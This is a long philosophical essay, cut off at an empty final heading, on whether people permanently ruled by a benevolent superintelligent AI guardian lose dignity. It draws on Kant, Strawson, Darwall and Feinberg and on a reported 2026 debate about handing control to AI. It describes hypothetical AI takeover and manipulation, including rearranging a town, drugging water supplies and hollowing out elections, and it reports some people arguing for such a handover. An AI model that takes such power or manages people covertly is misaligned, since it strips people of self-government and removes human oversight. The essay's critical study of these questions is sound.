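# Human dignity and being treated as a permanent ward of superintelligent AI

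## What it means to be a permanent ward of a superintelligent AI

A ward is a person whose guardian makes decisions for them. The guardian's job is to act for the ward's good, and the ward cannot dismiss the guardian. Children are wards, and so are some adults whom a court has found unable to look after themselves. Since at least 1970, people who work on AI have talked about humanity ending up in a similar position under a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

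Most worries about superintelligence concern a hostile or careless AI, but the question of dignity arises even if the AI looks after people competently and permanently, and they are comfortable and do not mind. Philosophers who think these people would still be wronged tend to draw on Immanuel Kant, on the idea that persons are answerable to one another, or on the republican tradition, in which a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind. Those who think they would not be wronged, or not necessarily, tend to hold that what matters is how well people's lives go, or that a person can depend on another for nearly everything and keep their dignity.

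### Guardianship among humans

Parents decide where a child lives and goes to school, and whether the child has an operation. The child can object, sometimes successfully, but cannot appoint different parents. A court appoints a guardian for an adult, typically when dementia, a brain injury or a severe intellectual disability makes the person unable to manage money or medical care. Some American states call all or part of this arrangement a conservatorship.

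A person is a ward when another party makes decisions for them, does so for their good, and keeps that power whether or not they like it. All three conditions are necessary. An employee follows orders, but the orders serve the firm, and the employee can resign. A prisoner cannot leave, but prisons are not built for prisoners' benefit. A patient who follows all her doctor's recommendations for forty years is not a ward, because she could change doctors at any time. Likewise, someone who asks a superintelligence about every decision and always takes its advice is not its ward as long as she really can stop.

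Human guardianship normally has a way out. Children grow up, a court can replace a bad guardian, and an adult who recovers can ask for their rights back. A Los Angeles court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008, and a judge ended it in 2021 after she pleaded with the court to do so. A superintelligence permanently in charge would have no court above it, and humanity would never reach an age at which the guardianship ended.

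The grounds for guardianship would also differ. A judge appoints a guardian after finding that an adult cannot do what most adults can. People under a superintelligence would easily pass that test and would be wards only because the AI was more capable. Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, draws the comparison directly, imagining an AI that puts the entire human race under a conservatorship for humanity's own good because it makes faster and better decisions than people ever could. People could then either assert themselves and get worse results, or submit. Krook also predicts that people who stop making decisions will lose the skill. If he is right, the guardianship might leave the great-grandchildren of the first wards unable to pass the judge's test, which would then seem to justify keeping them as wards.

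A guardian does not have to decide everything. Parents let children pick their games, and an AI guardian might let people pick their careers, spouses and religions while it decides the direction of civilisation. In Krook's version, the AI also makes everyday choices about dinner and dates. In either version, people remain wards if the guardian sets limits on what they may choose and they cannot change those limits.

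### The contented ward

The test case for the question of dignity is a contented ward, someone who is comfortable and does not mind living under a permanent AI guardian that is benevolent and more competent than any human. This guardian does not abuse or exploit the ward, run the ward's life badly or make the ward miserable, so the usual objections do not apply. But the arrangement cannot be defended as only a stage, and being temporary is much of what makes childhood acceptable.

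Whether anyone could build such a guardian is a separate and very hard problem. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, calls it the "Friendly AI" problem and assumes for the sake of argument that it has been solved. Krook likewise assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. These assumptions separate objections to how the guardian behaves from objections to the relation itself. Someone who dislikes wardship only because the guardian might turn cruel or misjudge what people need has no complaint left if it does neither. But even a guardian that behaves well keeps the power to behave otherwise, and Sparrow's case against AI guardians rests on that power.

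An older, similar case is the "happy slave". Krook recalls that defenders of slavery in the American South, including George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, called the people they enslaved happy and content. Krook replies in part that the happiness was not real, citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. That reply succeeds against Fitzhugh, but it does not apply to the contented ward, whose comfort is real by stipulation. Her guardian, unlike a slaveholder, also takes nothing from her labour, so if she is wronged, the wrong must be something other than false happiness or exploitation.

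"Does not mind" can describe quite different wards, and what there is to object to depends on which one is meant. One does not know she is a ward. Elections take place and ministers sign papers, but the AI has arranged matters so that neither affects what happens. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore." The people Harari describes might notice their own bewilderment, whereas the unaware ward is confident that she understands her situation.

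Another ward knows exactly who is in charge and shrugs, much as most people shrug at having no say in interest rates. Yet another does not mind because the guardian made sure of it, through schooling, persuasion, or some more direct change to her brain. One can object that the unaware ward was deceived and that the altered ward was tampered with. Neither objection applies to the ward who knows and shrugs, so she is the hardest case for anyone who believes that contented wards are wronged. In practice the boundaries between these cases will blur, because people get used to what they cannot change, and a ward's circumstances may do much to make her content without anyone having planned it.

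People alive when an AI takes charge lose the self-rule they had, and they may have agreed to this or fought it. People born a century later never had self-rule to lose, and nobody asked them whether they wanted an AI in charge. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), the essayist Jack Despain Zhou wrote with this second group in mind. His daughter was about to be born, and he did not want to watch her "swept up in a future of someone else's design."

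### Dignity, harm and wrong

Dignity, in the broadest sense, is the standing a person has that others must respect. People also use the word in several narrower senses, and a contented ward's dignity depends on which one is meant.

Dignity sometimes means the worth that every human being has simply as a person, which is equal in everyone and can't be earned or forfeited. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights uses the word in this sense when it says that all human beings are born equal in dignity. If nobody can lose this worth, no guardian can take it from a ward, though a guardian could still fail to respect it.

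In an older sense, dignity means rank. Roman *dignitas* belonged to senators and magistrates, and people still speak of the dignity of a judge's office. On one view, modern equality gives everyone a rank that only a few once held. Wards of a superintelligent AI, even contented ones, could be equal to one another but not to their guardian.

When nurses and hospice workers talk about dignity, they usually mean concrete living conditions, such as having clean sheets and privacy and not having to beg. By that standard, a contented ward of a superintelligent AI probably lives with more dignity than most people alive today.

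Dignity can also mean the standing to make claims, which is the authority to demand something of others and hold them to account. A lender has this standing against a borrower, but someone hoping for a gift of money does not have it against the giver, even if the money arrives. Philosophers call it second-personal standing because people exercise it by addressing a "you". Whether the contented ward has it in practice depends on how the guardian treats her objections. The stipulations allow the guardian either to answer them as claims or to record them as information about her mood and adjust her surroundings accordingly.

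Because "dignity" has so many senses, people can easily talk past one another. Someone who says wardship destroys dignity and someone who says nothing can destroy it may not actually disagree, if the first means rank and the second means worth.

We also need to distinguish harming people, which makes their lives go worse, from wronging them, which violates what they are owed. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from an older bakery may ruin its owner, which harms him but doesn't wrong him. Suppose instead that a surgeon, during a knee operation, removes a mole that the patient had told her to leave alone, and that the mole would have turned cancerous. The patient is better off, but most people would say that the surgeon wronged him.

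Krook calls the loss of autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate." This is a claim about what makes a life go well. Someone could reject it, believing that the contented ward's life is better than any she would have made for herself, and still think she is wronged, as the surgeon's patient is. Someone else might say that she isn't wronged if her life is going as well as it possibly could. Much of the disagreement about wardship is between these two views.

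### From Minsky's pets to the handover debate of 2026

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He then gave the best-known image of this condition: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (quoted by Sparrow). A pet is worse off than a ward, since an owner may keep a pet for the owner's own pleasure. Elon Musk still says that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, prefers the kinder image of AI caring for people as a mother cares for a baby.

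This became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when many people inside the AI companies were convinced that superintelligence was close. The dispute centred on "handover", the deliberate transfer of control over humanity's direction to AI. By early November the blogger Scott Alexander had published an essay defending the idea. In the fifth version he described, titled "God", people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (that its aims are the ones they meant it to have), and then tell it to arrange everything as it sees fit. Alexander wrote that he would rather let such an AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity.

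Ruxandra Teslo (2026) answered him on 11 November in *Handing over humanity*. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and was struck by how calmly people there expected to give up control. Someone who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other and that it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo describes the people living after a handover as "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" whose direction they no longer decide, which very nearly describes the contented ward. She asks what democracy would mean there, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Her evidence about opinion in San Francisco comes from conversations, and she adds that the builders' belief in this future does not guarantee that it will happen.

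Zhou's essay followed on 25 November. He had read Alexander, whom he counts among his role models as a writer, and responded, "I don't want this." He holds that perfect alignment is impossible, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, and that no single power deserves authority over all of them. He also wrote "I do not consent" to put his refusal on record for any person or machine that might later read it.

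On the same day, Mills reported in Axios that, according to unnamed sources, a common view inside the AI company Anthropic favoured giving up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The sources said some employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills also cited a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

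Amodei replied within hours in a long post on X. He wrote that the suggestion that he wanted to "surrender human free will" was absurd, and that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said his view was "mixed" on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He likened the question to the old argument over autocracy. Castro reports him as saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Mills notes that he had earlier spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and also of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if that means worse decisions.

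His rivals say much the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not be okay with one. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. These men all run or help run companies that sell AI to a public that polls show is wary of it, so their statements are better evidence of what they are willing to defend in public than of what they expect to happen.

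In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argued that a truly democratic process would start with the question of whether to build the technology at all.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, published on 4 December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the Axios framing uncharitable and Amodei's post consistent with his earlier public statements. He also listed others who reject handover, including the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak. But every alternative he knew of, except not building superintelligence, seemed to him either worse than handover or too unstable to last. A day later, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one could still reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

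## Kant on dignity, self-legislation and guardianship

Immanuel Kant lived in eighteenth-century Prussia, under kings who ruled without an elected parliament. He thought that a ruler wrongs his subjects if he looks after them as a father looks after small children, even if he means well. His case rests partly on his ethics, which explains what dignity is and why everyone has it, and partly on his theory of right, which concerns what people may force one another to do or not do. A person could accept either without the other, and they lead to different objections to a superintelligent guardian.

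### Price and dignity

In Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), everything of worth has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if an equivalent could replace it, and a dignity if it has no equivalent. Skilled labour has a market price, and even wit has a price of a sort, since people value it for the pleasure it gives. Dignity is a worth that nobody can weigh against other goods, so no amount of comfort can make up for disregarding it.

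According to Kant, human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality, and they are capable of morality because they can give themselves laws. If moral law came from somewhere else, such as a king's command or the desire to be happy, people would need a motive for obeying it, perhaps fear or hope of reward, and anyone who lacked the motive would have no duty. Yet the duty not to make a lying promise seems to hold whatever one wants. Kant concludes that unconditional duties are possible only if each person's own reason is the source of the law, and the law is one she could will for everyone. He calls this self-legislation autonomy, which is quite different from doing as one pleases and does not depend on being clever.

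From this he derives a rule, usually called the Formula of Humanity, that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip and has his own purposes in making it. Someone who borrows money on a false promise uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not share the purpose of the deception.

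A benevolent guardian seems unlike the lying borrower, since it wants nothing from its ward. But a note in Allen Wood's translation of Kant explains "humanity" in the formula as the capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into an idea of happiness. A guardian that keeps someone comfortable by overruling the ends she sets treats that capacity as an obstacle. Kant does think people have a duty to make others happy, but he describes it as adopting the other person's ends as far as possible, which differs from choosing her ends for her.

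### Being one's own master

Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797) recognises only one right that people have simply by being human, the right to freedom. He defines it as "independence from being constrained by another's choice" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*), provided that everyone else can have the same independence under a universal law. For Kant this includes equality, which means that nobody may bind me to more than I can bind them to in return. This is what he means by being one's own master. A shopkeeper whose landlord can sue her for the rent is still her own master, because she can sue him for the repairs. *The Right to Freedom* (S. M. Love, 2025) contrasts this view with the more familiar idea that freedom is simply the absence of interference.

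Good character does not solve the problem this right is meant to address. The chapter *Independence and Kant's Positive Conception of Freedom*, in *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory*, edited by Brecher and Hirsch (2025), retells an example from Kant's lectures. A hunter shoots a wild animal, which runs onto a neighbour's land and dies there. The hunter claims it because he shot it, and the neighbour claims it because it is on his land. Both may be honest and friendly, but without a law to settle the matter, whichever of them imposes his view violates the other's right, so they need a general law that binds them both.

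Kant changed his mind about who should make such laws, according to the same chapter in Brecher and Hirsch. In 1784 he asked only whether a people *could* impose a given law on itself, and a king can apply that test without consulting anyone. By the mid-1790s he wanted citizens to make the laws themselves, through elected representatives. On this later view, an unelected ruler counts as a despot, however enlightened, because he binds others who cannot bind him.

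A superintelligence might pass the earlier test better than any parliament, since it could work out in great detail which laws people could accept, but it would automatically fail the later one. Arthur Ripstein, whose interpretation the chapter disputes, thinks that even the later Kant leaves lawmaking to officials who take up everyone's point of view. But Ripstein seems to assume that citizens choose these officials, so his reading doesn't support rule by an unelected guardian either.

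### Paternal government

In *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right*, part of a 1793 essay, Kant imagines a government founded on benevolence, like a father's towards his children. Its subjects rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls such a government "the greatest conceivable despotism".

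Kant calls paternal government the greatest conceivable despotism because it suspends its subjects' entire freedom and leaves them with no rights whatsoever. An ordinary tyrant who seizes a farm violates the farmer's right to it, and the farmer can say so. Under a paternal government, the farmer has the farm because the ruler thinks it is good for him. If the ruler takes it away for the farmer's own benefit, the farmer can complain only that the ruler has misjudged what is good for him.

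According to the reference article *Despotism*, Kant applied the word "despotism" to paternalism, to law and force without freedom, and to a state in which the same person makes the laws and carries them out. An AI that ran everything permanently would probably be despotic in all three senses.

The designers of an AI guardian could avoid part of the objection by having it let each ward decide what happiness means to her and then help her pursue it. She would no longer rely on the guardian's judgement about how she should be happy, but she would still rely on its kindness, because she would live as she chose only with its permission and within limits she had no part in setting. Kant contrasts paternal government with patriotic government, in which everyone, including the head of state, may defend the rights of the commonwealth but nobody may use the commonwealth as they please.

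Kant's essay *What is Enlightenment?* (1784) describes guardianship from the ward's side. Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without guidance from another, and his German word for it, *Unmündigkeit*, also means being legally under age. He blames laziness and cowardice for most of it. He says it is easy to let a book understand for us, a pastor act as our conscience and a doctor choose our diet. The guardians who have "so benevolently" taken charge warn people that walking alone is dangerous. In time people grow fond of being led, and they really cannot think for themselves because nobody has ever let them try.

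Kant therefore expected guardianship to make people both content and incapable, and Krook predicts much the same of AI. But Kant's guardians exaggerate the danger, and he is confident that their wards would learn to walk after a few falls. A superintelligence could truthfully tell people that they would always do worse without it, which weakens the comparison. Kant's complaint about exaggeration would then fail, though his complaint about paternal government would still hold, because it does not depend on the ruler being wrong about what is good for people.

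### Guardians who prepare people to do without them

In the same essay Kant praised an absolute monarch, Frederick the Great, whose policy he summed up as letting people argue as much as they liked so long as they obeyed. Robert Taylor (2006) argues in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought* that this praise was sincere, that Kant never withdrew it, and that he supported such rule only as a route to representative government. The king keeps order while people write, publish and criticise, and gradually become able to govern themselves. Kant compares free thinking to a seed inside a hard shell. Taylor takes the shell to be the king's power, which protects the seed until the seed breaks it open.

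On Taylor's reading, Kant expected kings to make this concession to get the money and talent they need to compete with other states, not out of generosity. Louis XVI left it to the people to deal with his debts, and sovereignty passed to them. On this view, absolute rule is enlightened only if it is "self-extinguishing". Taylor uses the same point to defend Kant against the charge of paternalism. A paternal ruler keeps subjects passive and happy, whereas Kant's monarch is supposed to prepare them for self-government.

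Taylor cites scholars who instead regard Kant's support for absolutism as a brief lapse or a compromise with the Prussian state. On those readings, Kant's principles are even less compatible with guardianship.

If Taylor is right, Kant could accept an AI guardian that was preparing people to take over from it. He could not accept a permanent one, and he calls a contract for permanent guardianship over a people null and void. A guardian might reply that it means to step down once people are ready, and Kant did let monarchs delay reform when their people were not ready. But if the guardian's care made people less capable every year, it could delay forever, so the reply holds only if people are actually learning to govern themselves.

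In Kant's account, kings gave up power because they needed their subjects' taxes and talent. A superintelligence that could produce everything for itself would need neither, so it would not face that pressure. It would step down only if its makers had built it to do so or if it decided to.

Kant tolerated a good deal of dependence. He denied the vote to servants, women and others who relied on someone else for their living, and called them passive citizens. But he insisted that a passive citizen must be able to work his way up to full citizenship. He excluded women from this, and Taylor finds no basis for the exclusion in Kant's own philosophy. The wards of a permanent AI guardian could not work their way up, so they would lack a chance that Kant thought the state owed even to servants.

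### The argument against permanent wardship

We can put Kant's case together as follows. Some premises belong to his ethics and some to his theory of right.

1. (Ethics) Every rational being has dignity, meaning a worth that has no equivalent, because she can give herself moral laws.
2. (Ethics) Others must therefore treat her capacity to set ends as an end, and cannot make up for disregarding it by keeping her comfortable.
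3. (Right) Everyone has an innate right to be her own master, so others may not bind her by their choice unless she can bind them equally under a common law.
4. (Right) Laws respect this right only if the people who must obey them also make them, at least through representatives.
5. (Right) A guardian may suspend self-government among people capable of it only while preparing them for it.
6. (The test case) A permanent AI guardian decides its wards' affairs. They are capable of self-government, but they cannot bind or dismiss the guardian, and it is not preparing them to govern themselves.
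7. (Conclusion) The guardian wrongs its wards, even if they are better off and do not mind.

Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that the guardian disrespects its wards, at least if it overrules the ends they set. Premises 3 to 5 support the claim that the guardian violates a right, even if it overrules nobody. Kant rejected revolution, so he would not have inferred that the wards may overthrow the guardian.

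Scholars dispute whether the second charge can stand without the first. Paul Guyer (2024) argues in *The Moral Foundation of Right* that right is the part of morality that people may enforce, so Kant's politics rests on the same foundation as his ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wood and Marcus Willaschek for the opposing view, that right does not derive directly from Kant's basic moral principle. If they are correct, someone who doubts that self-legislation is the source of all duty could still accept premises 3 to 5.

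The argument relies heavily on premise 4 to rule out a guardian that makes only laws people could accept. Kant seems to have changed his position on this premise.

### Can a guardian violate a dignity that nobody can lose?

One possible objection is that wardship cannot offend against dignity, because dignity is a worth that nobody can lose. Kant himself writes that external relations do not change what a thing essentially is, and that even the highest being must judge a person by what gives her absolute worth, apart from those relations. Being a ward is an external relation, so on this view a contented ward has exactly as much dignity as a free citizen and has nothing to complain about.

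The Kantian can agree with the first half of that and deny the second. A stolen bicycle still belongs to its owner, which is why the owner has a complaint. In the same way, a person keeps her dignity when others fail to respect it. If mistreatment could remove her dignity, people who mistreated her badly enough would no longer be wronging her.

Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, gives this reply a firmer basis. He argues that dignity is a status, not an especially high value as many interpreters think. On his account of Kant, value belongs to states of affairs that people should bring about, such as someone's being happy, whereas dignity belongs to existing persons and limits what others may do to them. If dignity were a value to be promoted, it might be right to use one person merely as a means to stop two others from being used that way, and a guardian might claim to promote its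 wards' dignity by ruling them. If dignity is a status, the guardian's claim makes no sense, because there is no quantity of dignity to increase.

Even so, the reply shows only that dignity can be violated. A nurse who feeds a paralysed man when he asks does not violate his dignity, so the other premises are needed to explain why a permanent guardian violates its ward's dignity.

### What external freedom adds

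Another objection is that much of moral life goes on inside a person. Even if a guardian decides where a ward lives, what work she does and which laws she obeys, she can still act on principle, for example by refusing to lie. Kant holds that the worth of a good action lies in the principle behind it, even if the action fails. Her self-legislation, the ground of her dignity, therefore seems to continue undisturbed. Kant also distinguishes inner freedom, or mastery over one's own passions, from the outer freedom that right protects. If a ward can have inner freedom without outer freedom, why does outer freedom matter?

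One answer is that people owe each other outer freedom regardless of its effect on anyone's character. Jailing an innocent man wrongs him even if he becomes a saint in prison.

Guyer finds another answer in notes Kant made in his own copy of a book he published in 1764. Kant writes that it is "absurd and perverse" for a human being to have no will of his own and for another soul to move his limbs. On Guyer's reading, everyone knows that other people have wills, and subjecting them to one's own will treats them as if they had none, which amounts to both asserting and denying that they have wills. Kant adds that subjection is the most terrible misfortune for someone accustomed to freedom. That remark would not apply to people born under an AI guardian, who would never have been accustomed to freedom, but subjecting them would involve the same contradiction.

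Outer freedom also gives a person more chances to act on her principles. For Kant, choosing differs from wishing because the person choosing is aware that her action can bring about what she chooses. A ward can promise to help her sister move house, but if the guardian decides who travels, it also decides whether she can keep the promise. Her will may still be perfectly good, but she has fewer chances to act on it.

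The chapter *Two Conceptions of Freedom in Kant's Political Philosophy*, also in Brecher and Hirsch, ties outer freedom more closely to self-legislation. It argues that the innate right mainly protects people against others who would place them under obligations. Someone who gives herself the moral law need not accept another person's commands unless her own reason tells her to, as it does when common laws are necessary for everyone's freedom. Being subject to a guardian's decrees would then be an affront to the ward's autonomy, even if her private virtue survived.

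This reading gives a strong objection to a guardian that issues commands, but a superintelligence might not need to issue any. It could adjust prices, news and chance meetings until people did what it had planned, without placing anyone under an obligation. The author acknowledges that assault raises a similar problem, because an attacker wrongs his victim without giving her any new duties. The author answers that freedom under universal law requires a rule against assault, which people may hold each other to. A Kantian could say the same about manipulation, or could read the innate right more broadly, as protection against every kind of constraint. But "constraint" does not easily describe the situation of someone who already wants what her guardian had in mind. To explain what is wrong in that case, a Kantian also needs an account of how one person may try to influence another.

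## Being managed rather than addressed

A man who thinks his wife drinks too much can tell her so, and she can agree, argue, or tell him to mind his own business. He can also water down her wine. This may work better, and she may never regret it, but he has stopped treating her as someone he has to convince. Several philosophers since the 1940s have tried to explain what is wrong with influencing people this way. Their explanations also apply to an AI guardian that never gives an order.

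### Strawson's two attitudes

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson begins *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture on free will, by observing how much people mind what others feel towards them. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more.

Excuses can soften resentment in different ways. "He was pushed" means that he intended no harm, and you still expect goodwill from him. "He's only a child" means that resentment is the wrong response to him altogether, at least for now. Strawson calls the ordinary outlook, in which people resent, thank and forgive one another, the participant attitude. He contrasts it with the objective attitude, seeing a person as an object of policy or treatment, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

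The objective attitude need not be cold. Strawson says it can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not gratitude, forgiveness, or the love that two adults feel for each other. You can fight someone you see this way, talk to him, and even negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel with him, and you can only pretend to reason with him.

Adults sometimes take this attitude to other normal adults, perhaps because they are tired of dealing with them or are making policy. They may then handle those people for their own benefit, for society's, or even for the benefit of the people being handled. A benevolent AI guardian could handle its wards for the wards' benefit all the time.

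Strawson thinks that human beings cannot keep up a purely objective attitude toward others for long, and that the isolation would be more than they could bear. A superintelligence may not share this limit. He also observes that parents of young children have to mix the objective attitude with the participant one, and that the mixture shifts toward the participant attitude as the child grows up. A permanent guardian might mix the two as well, but its mixture would never need to shift.

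### Darwall and the stepped-on foot

Strawson says that if people could choose to give up the participant attitude, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose. He doesn't argue that the objective attitude wrongs anyone. A defender of wardship could accept his test and argue that the gains are larger. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall builds on Strawson, but on his theory gains and losses alone cannot settle the matter.

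Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, illustrates the theory with the example of someone standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain and hope that he feels sorry for you. He would then think of your pain as a bad thing that anyone able to stop it has reason to stop, and he happens to be able to. You would not have to speak, since a whimper might do. Or you could demand that he get off. You would then be claiming the authority to require this of him, and if he accepts the demand, he also accepts that you may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls the reason you give him by making the demand second-personal, because it would not exist if people had no authority to make demands of one another.

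Darwall also imagines a man who never steps on anyone's foot because he follows a rule against it. He puts this rule above everything else, but he doesn't think he answers to anyone for following it, not even to God. In Darwall's view, he does not respect other people as persons, because he recognises nothing that they could demand of him. An AI guardian with an unbreakable rule against harming its wards might be very like this man.

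The theory rests on four ideas, which Darwall defines in terms of one another:

- You have authority over someone if he has a second-personal reason to comply with your valid demands and is accountable to you for complying.
- A demand is valid if you have the authority to make it, so that he has a second-personal reason to comply and some accountability to you for doing so.
- He is accountable to you if you have the authority to make some valid demand of him.
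- A second-personal reason is one that comes from a valid demand.

Darwall intends the circle. He thinks no premises from outside it can support a conclusion inside it, so the fact that something would be good for a person never by itself gives anyone the authority to require it of her. Even if a guardian knew everything about what is good for its wards, that knowledge would not make them answerable to it.

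Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, applies this to paternalism. In his example, a middle-aged woman returns to her parents' house, and they press her to eat her broccoli. They love her and have concluded that she will be better off if she eats it, even after taking into account how much making her own decisions contributes to her well-being. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly mistaken, but his main objection is that they fail to recognise her authority to make such choices herself, and this would hold even if they were right.

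The daughter could try to persuade her parents that leaving her alone would be best for her health and happiness. If she succeeded, they would stop for the same reason they started, concern for her welfare. Or she could tell them to stop because it is her decision. The contented ward's guardian is like these parents, except that it correctly calculates what is best for the ward.

Addressing someone also involves assumptions about them. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups. She assumes that she has the authority to give the order and that it gives him a new reason to do push-ups. She also assumes that he can recognise this reason and act on it, rather than only out of fear of detention. If he disobeys without an excuse, she will blame him, and in doing so she assumes that he should be able to see for himself that he is to blame. She therefore assumes that he can hold himself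 to the order, and in that respect he has the same authority as she does. Darwall concludes that even someone giving orders to a subordinate must presuppose that they are equals as persons. In the interview *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) includes requests, entreaties and reproaches in the second-person standpoint as well as demands.

Someone can care for you without assuming that you could ever understand their reasons. A doctor, for example, can judge that you should take your medicine, and even say "Trust me", without making that assumption.

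### Five ways to stop people diving off a wall

Suppose people in a seaside town like to dive off the harbour wall, and every few summers one of them breaks his neck. To end the diving, the AI that runs the town could argue with the divers, order them to stop, offer them an incentive, rearrange their surroundings, or alter their desires.

The AI might begin by telling the divers how shallow the water gets and what happened to the last man who misjudged it. They can measure the depth themselves, reply that they dive only at high tide, or say the risk is worth it. The AI is addressing them, though Darwall would say it addresses their beliefs, since advice makes no direct claim on what anyone does.

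Even here, much depends on what the AI does with the divers' replies. If it chooses its sentences by calculating which will work on them, and nothing they say could change its mind, it is only pretending to reason with them. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, Korsgaard (2007) finds something especially perverse in lying to people and in commanding slaves, because each uses a person's mind as a means. Arguing with people only to get a result from them comes close to this, even if every sentence is true.

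Next, the AI might forbid diving. On Darwall's account, it would address people more directly by giving a legitimate order than by arguing, because it would be making a claim on their conduct and holding them answerable for it. This is so even though an order seems less respectful. But the order is legitimate only if the AI has the authority to give it, and expertise does not confer that authority. *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics* (Stern, 2014) recounts Darwall's example of an expert in Chinese cooking. You would cook a better meal if you did whatever the expert told you, but he has no right to insist. Likewise, knowing more about tides does not entitle the AI to forbid anything. If it lacks the authority, its order is an attempt to impose its will, though people can at least recognise the order and defy it.

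When an AI offers people an incentive, it has usually stopped addressing them. It might work out the smallest bribe that would succeed, then offer free swimming pool passes to anyone who stays off the wall for a month. Darwall calls this sort of thing "goading". Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person* explains that to goad someone is to announce that something she already wants or fears will follow from what she does. The diver does not have to accept that anyone may ask her to stop, and the AI needs to know only what incentive would be enough.

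Some incentives are ways of addressing people rather than managing them. If people could accept a fine as a fair penalty for breaking a legitimate rule, fining them holds them to that rule, just as the sergeant may remind the private about detention. If the AI makes an open bargain with the divers and they can hold it to its side, they gain a claim against it. But bargaining alone is not enough, because Strawson thinks one can negotiate with a person while seeing her entirely objectively.

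The AI could instead raise the railings, put on free concerts at low tide and move the bus stop to the other end of town. It would then no longer be addressing the divers, who may not even notice that it has acted. People do this to one another all the time with railings and speed bumps, and few feel insulted. One reason may be that residents can find out who put up the railing, complain to the council and vote for someone who will take it down. The railing is then part of an arrangement in which people answer to one another. Wards could also find out about the railing, but they could not make the AI answer for it.

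Finally, the AI could add a drug to the water supply so that heights lose their appeal. A diver who discovered the trick with the concerts could still say, "I wanted to dive, and you stopped me." After the drug, nobody wants to dive, so the AI has removed the likely objection along with the habit. But altering desires is not always management. If a smoker asks her doctor for a drug to stop her cravings, the doctor acts at her request and answers to her if it goes wrong.

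In this example, the AI addresses people less when it offers them an incentive, and no longer addresses them at all by the time it is rearranging the town. But the method doesn't entirely determine whether people are being managed or addressed, since an AI can manage people with arguments, and a doctor can respect a patient while changing what she wants. It also depends on whether the person could answer back and whether the answer could make any difference.

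### Nowheresville

A guardian might avoid all these techniques and simply be kind. In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Joel Feinberg (1970) imagines a world called Nowheresville that is full of benevolence, compassion and sympathy, but where hardly anyone has rights. Its people may have duties and deserve rewards, but nobody can claim anything as their due. If a man there loses his house, his neighbours will probably rebuild it. If they don't, he can be disappointed, but he can't say they owed it to him.

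Feinberg thinks rights matter largely because people can claim what they have a right to. He says claiming lets them "look others in the eye" and feel that they are anyone's equal, in a passage that Darwall quotes. The contented ward would live in something like Nowheresville, Feinberg's imagined world where people are kind but have no rights, except that nearly all the kindness would come from one source.

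Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of class notes on Feinberg, accepts that claiming is distinctive but doubts that self-respect depends on it. People in Nowheresville could still stand up for themselves by criticising one another, for example by telling a neighbour who leaves rubbish in their yard that he has behaved badly. Further notes from Pomona College point out that neither criticising him nor making a claim against him will physically keep the rubbish out.

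This is a good objection to what Feinberg says about self-respect, and a contented ward might well respect herself. But while anyone can criticise the neighbour, if you have a claim against him you can also forgive him, let him off, or demand that he clean up. Darwall thinks that only the injured person has this standing. In Nowheresville the neighbour might clean up because he felt ashamed, but he would not owe it to you, so you could not release him from it.

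### Law and management

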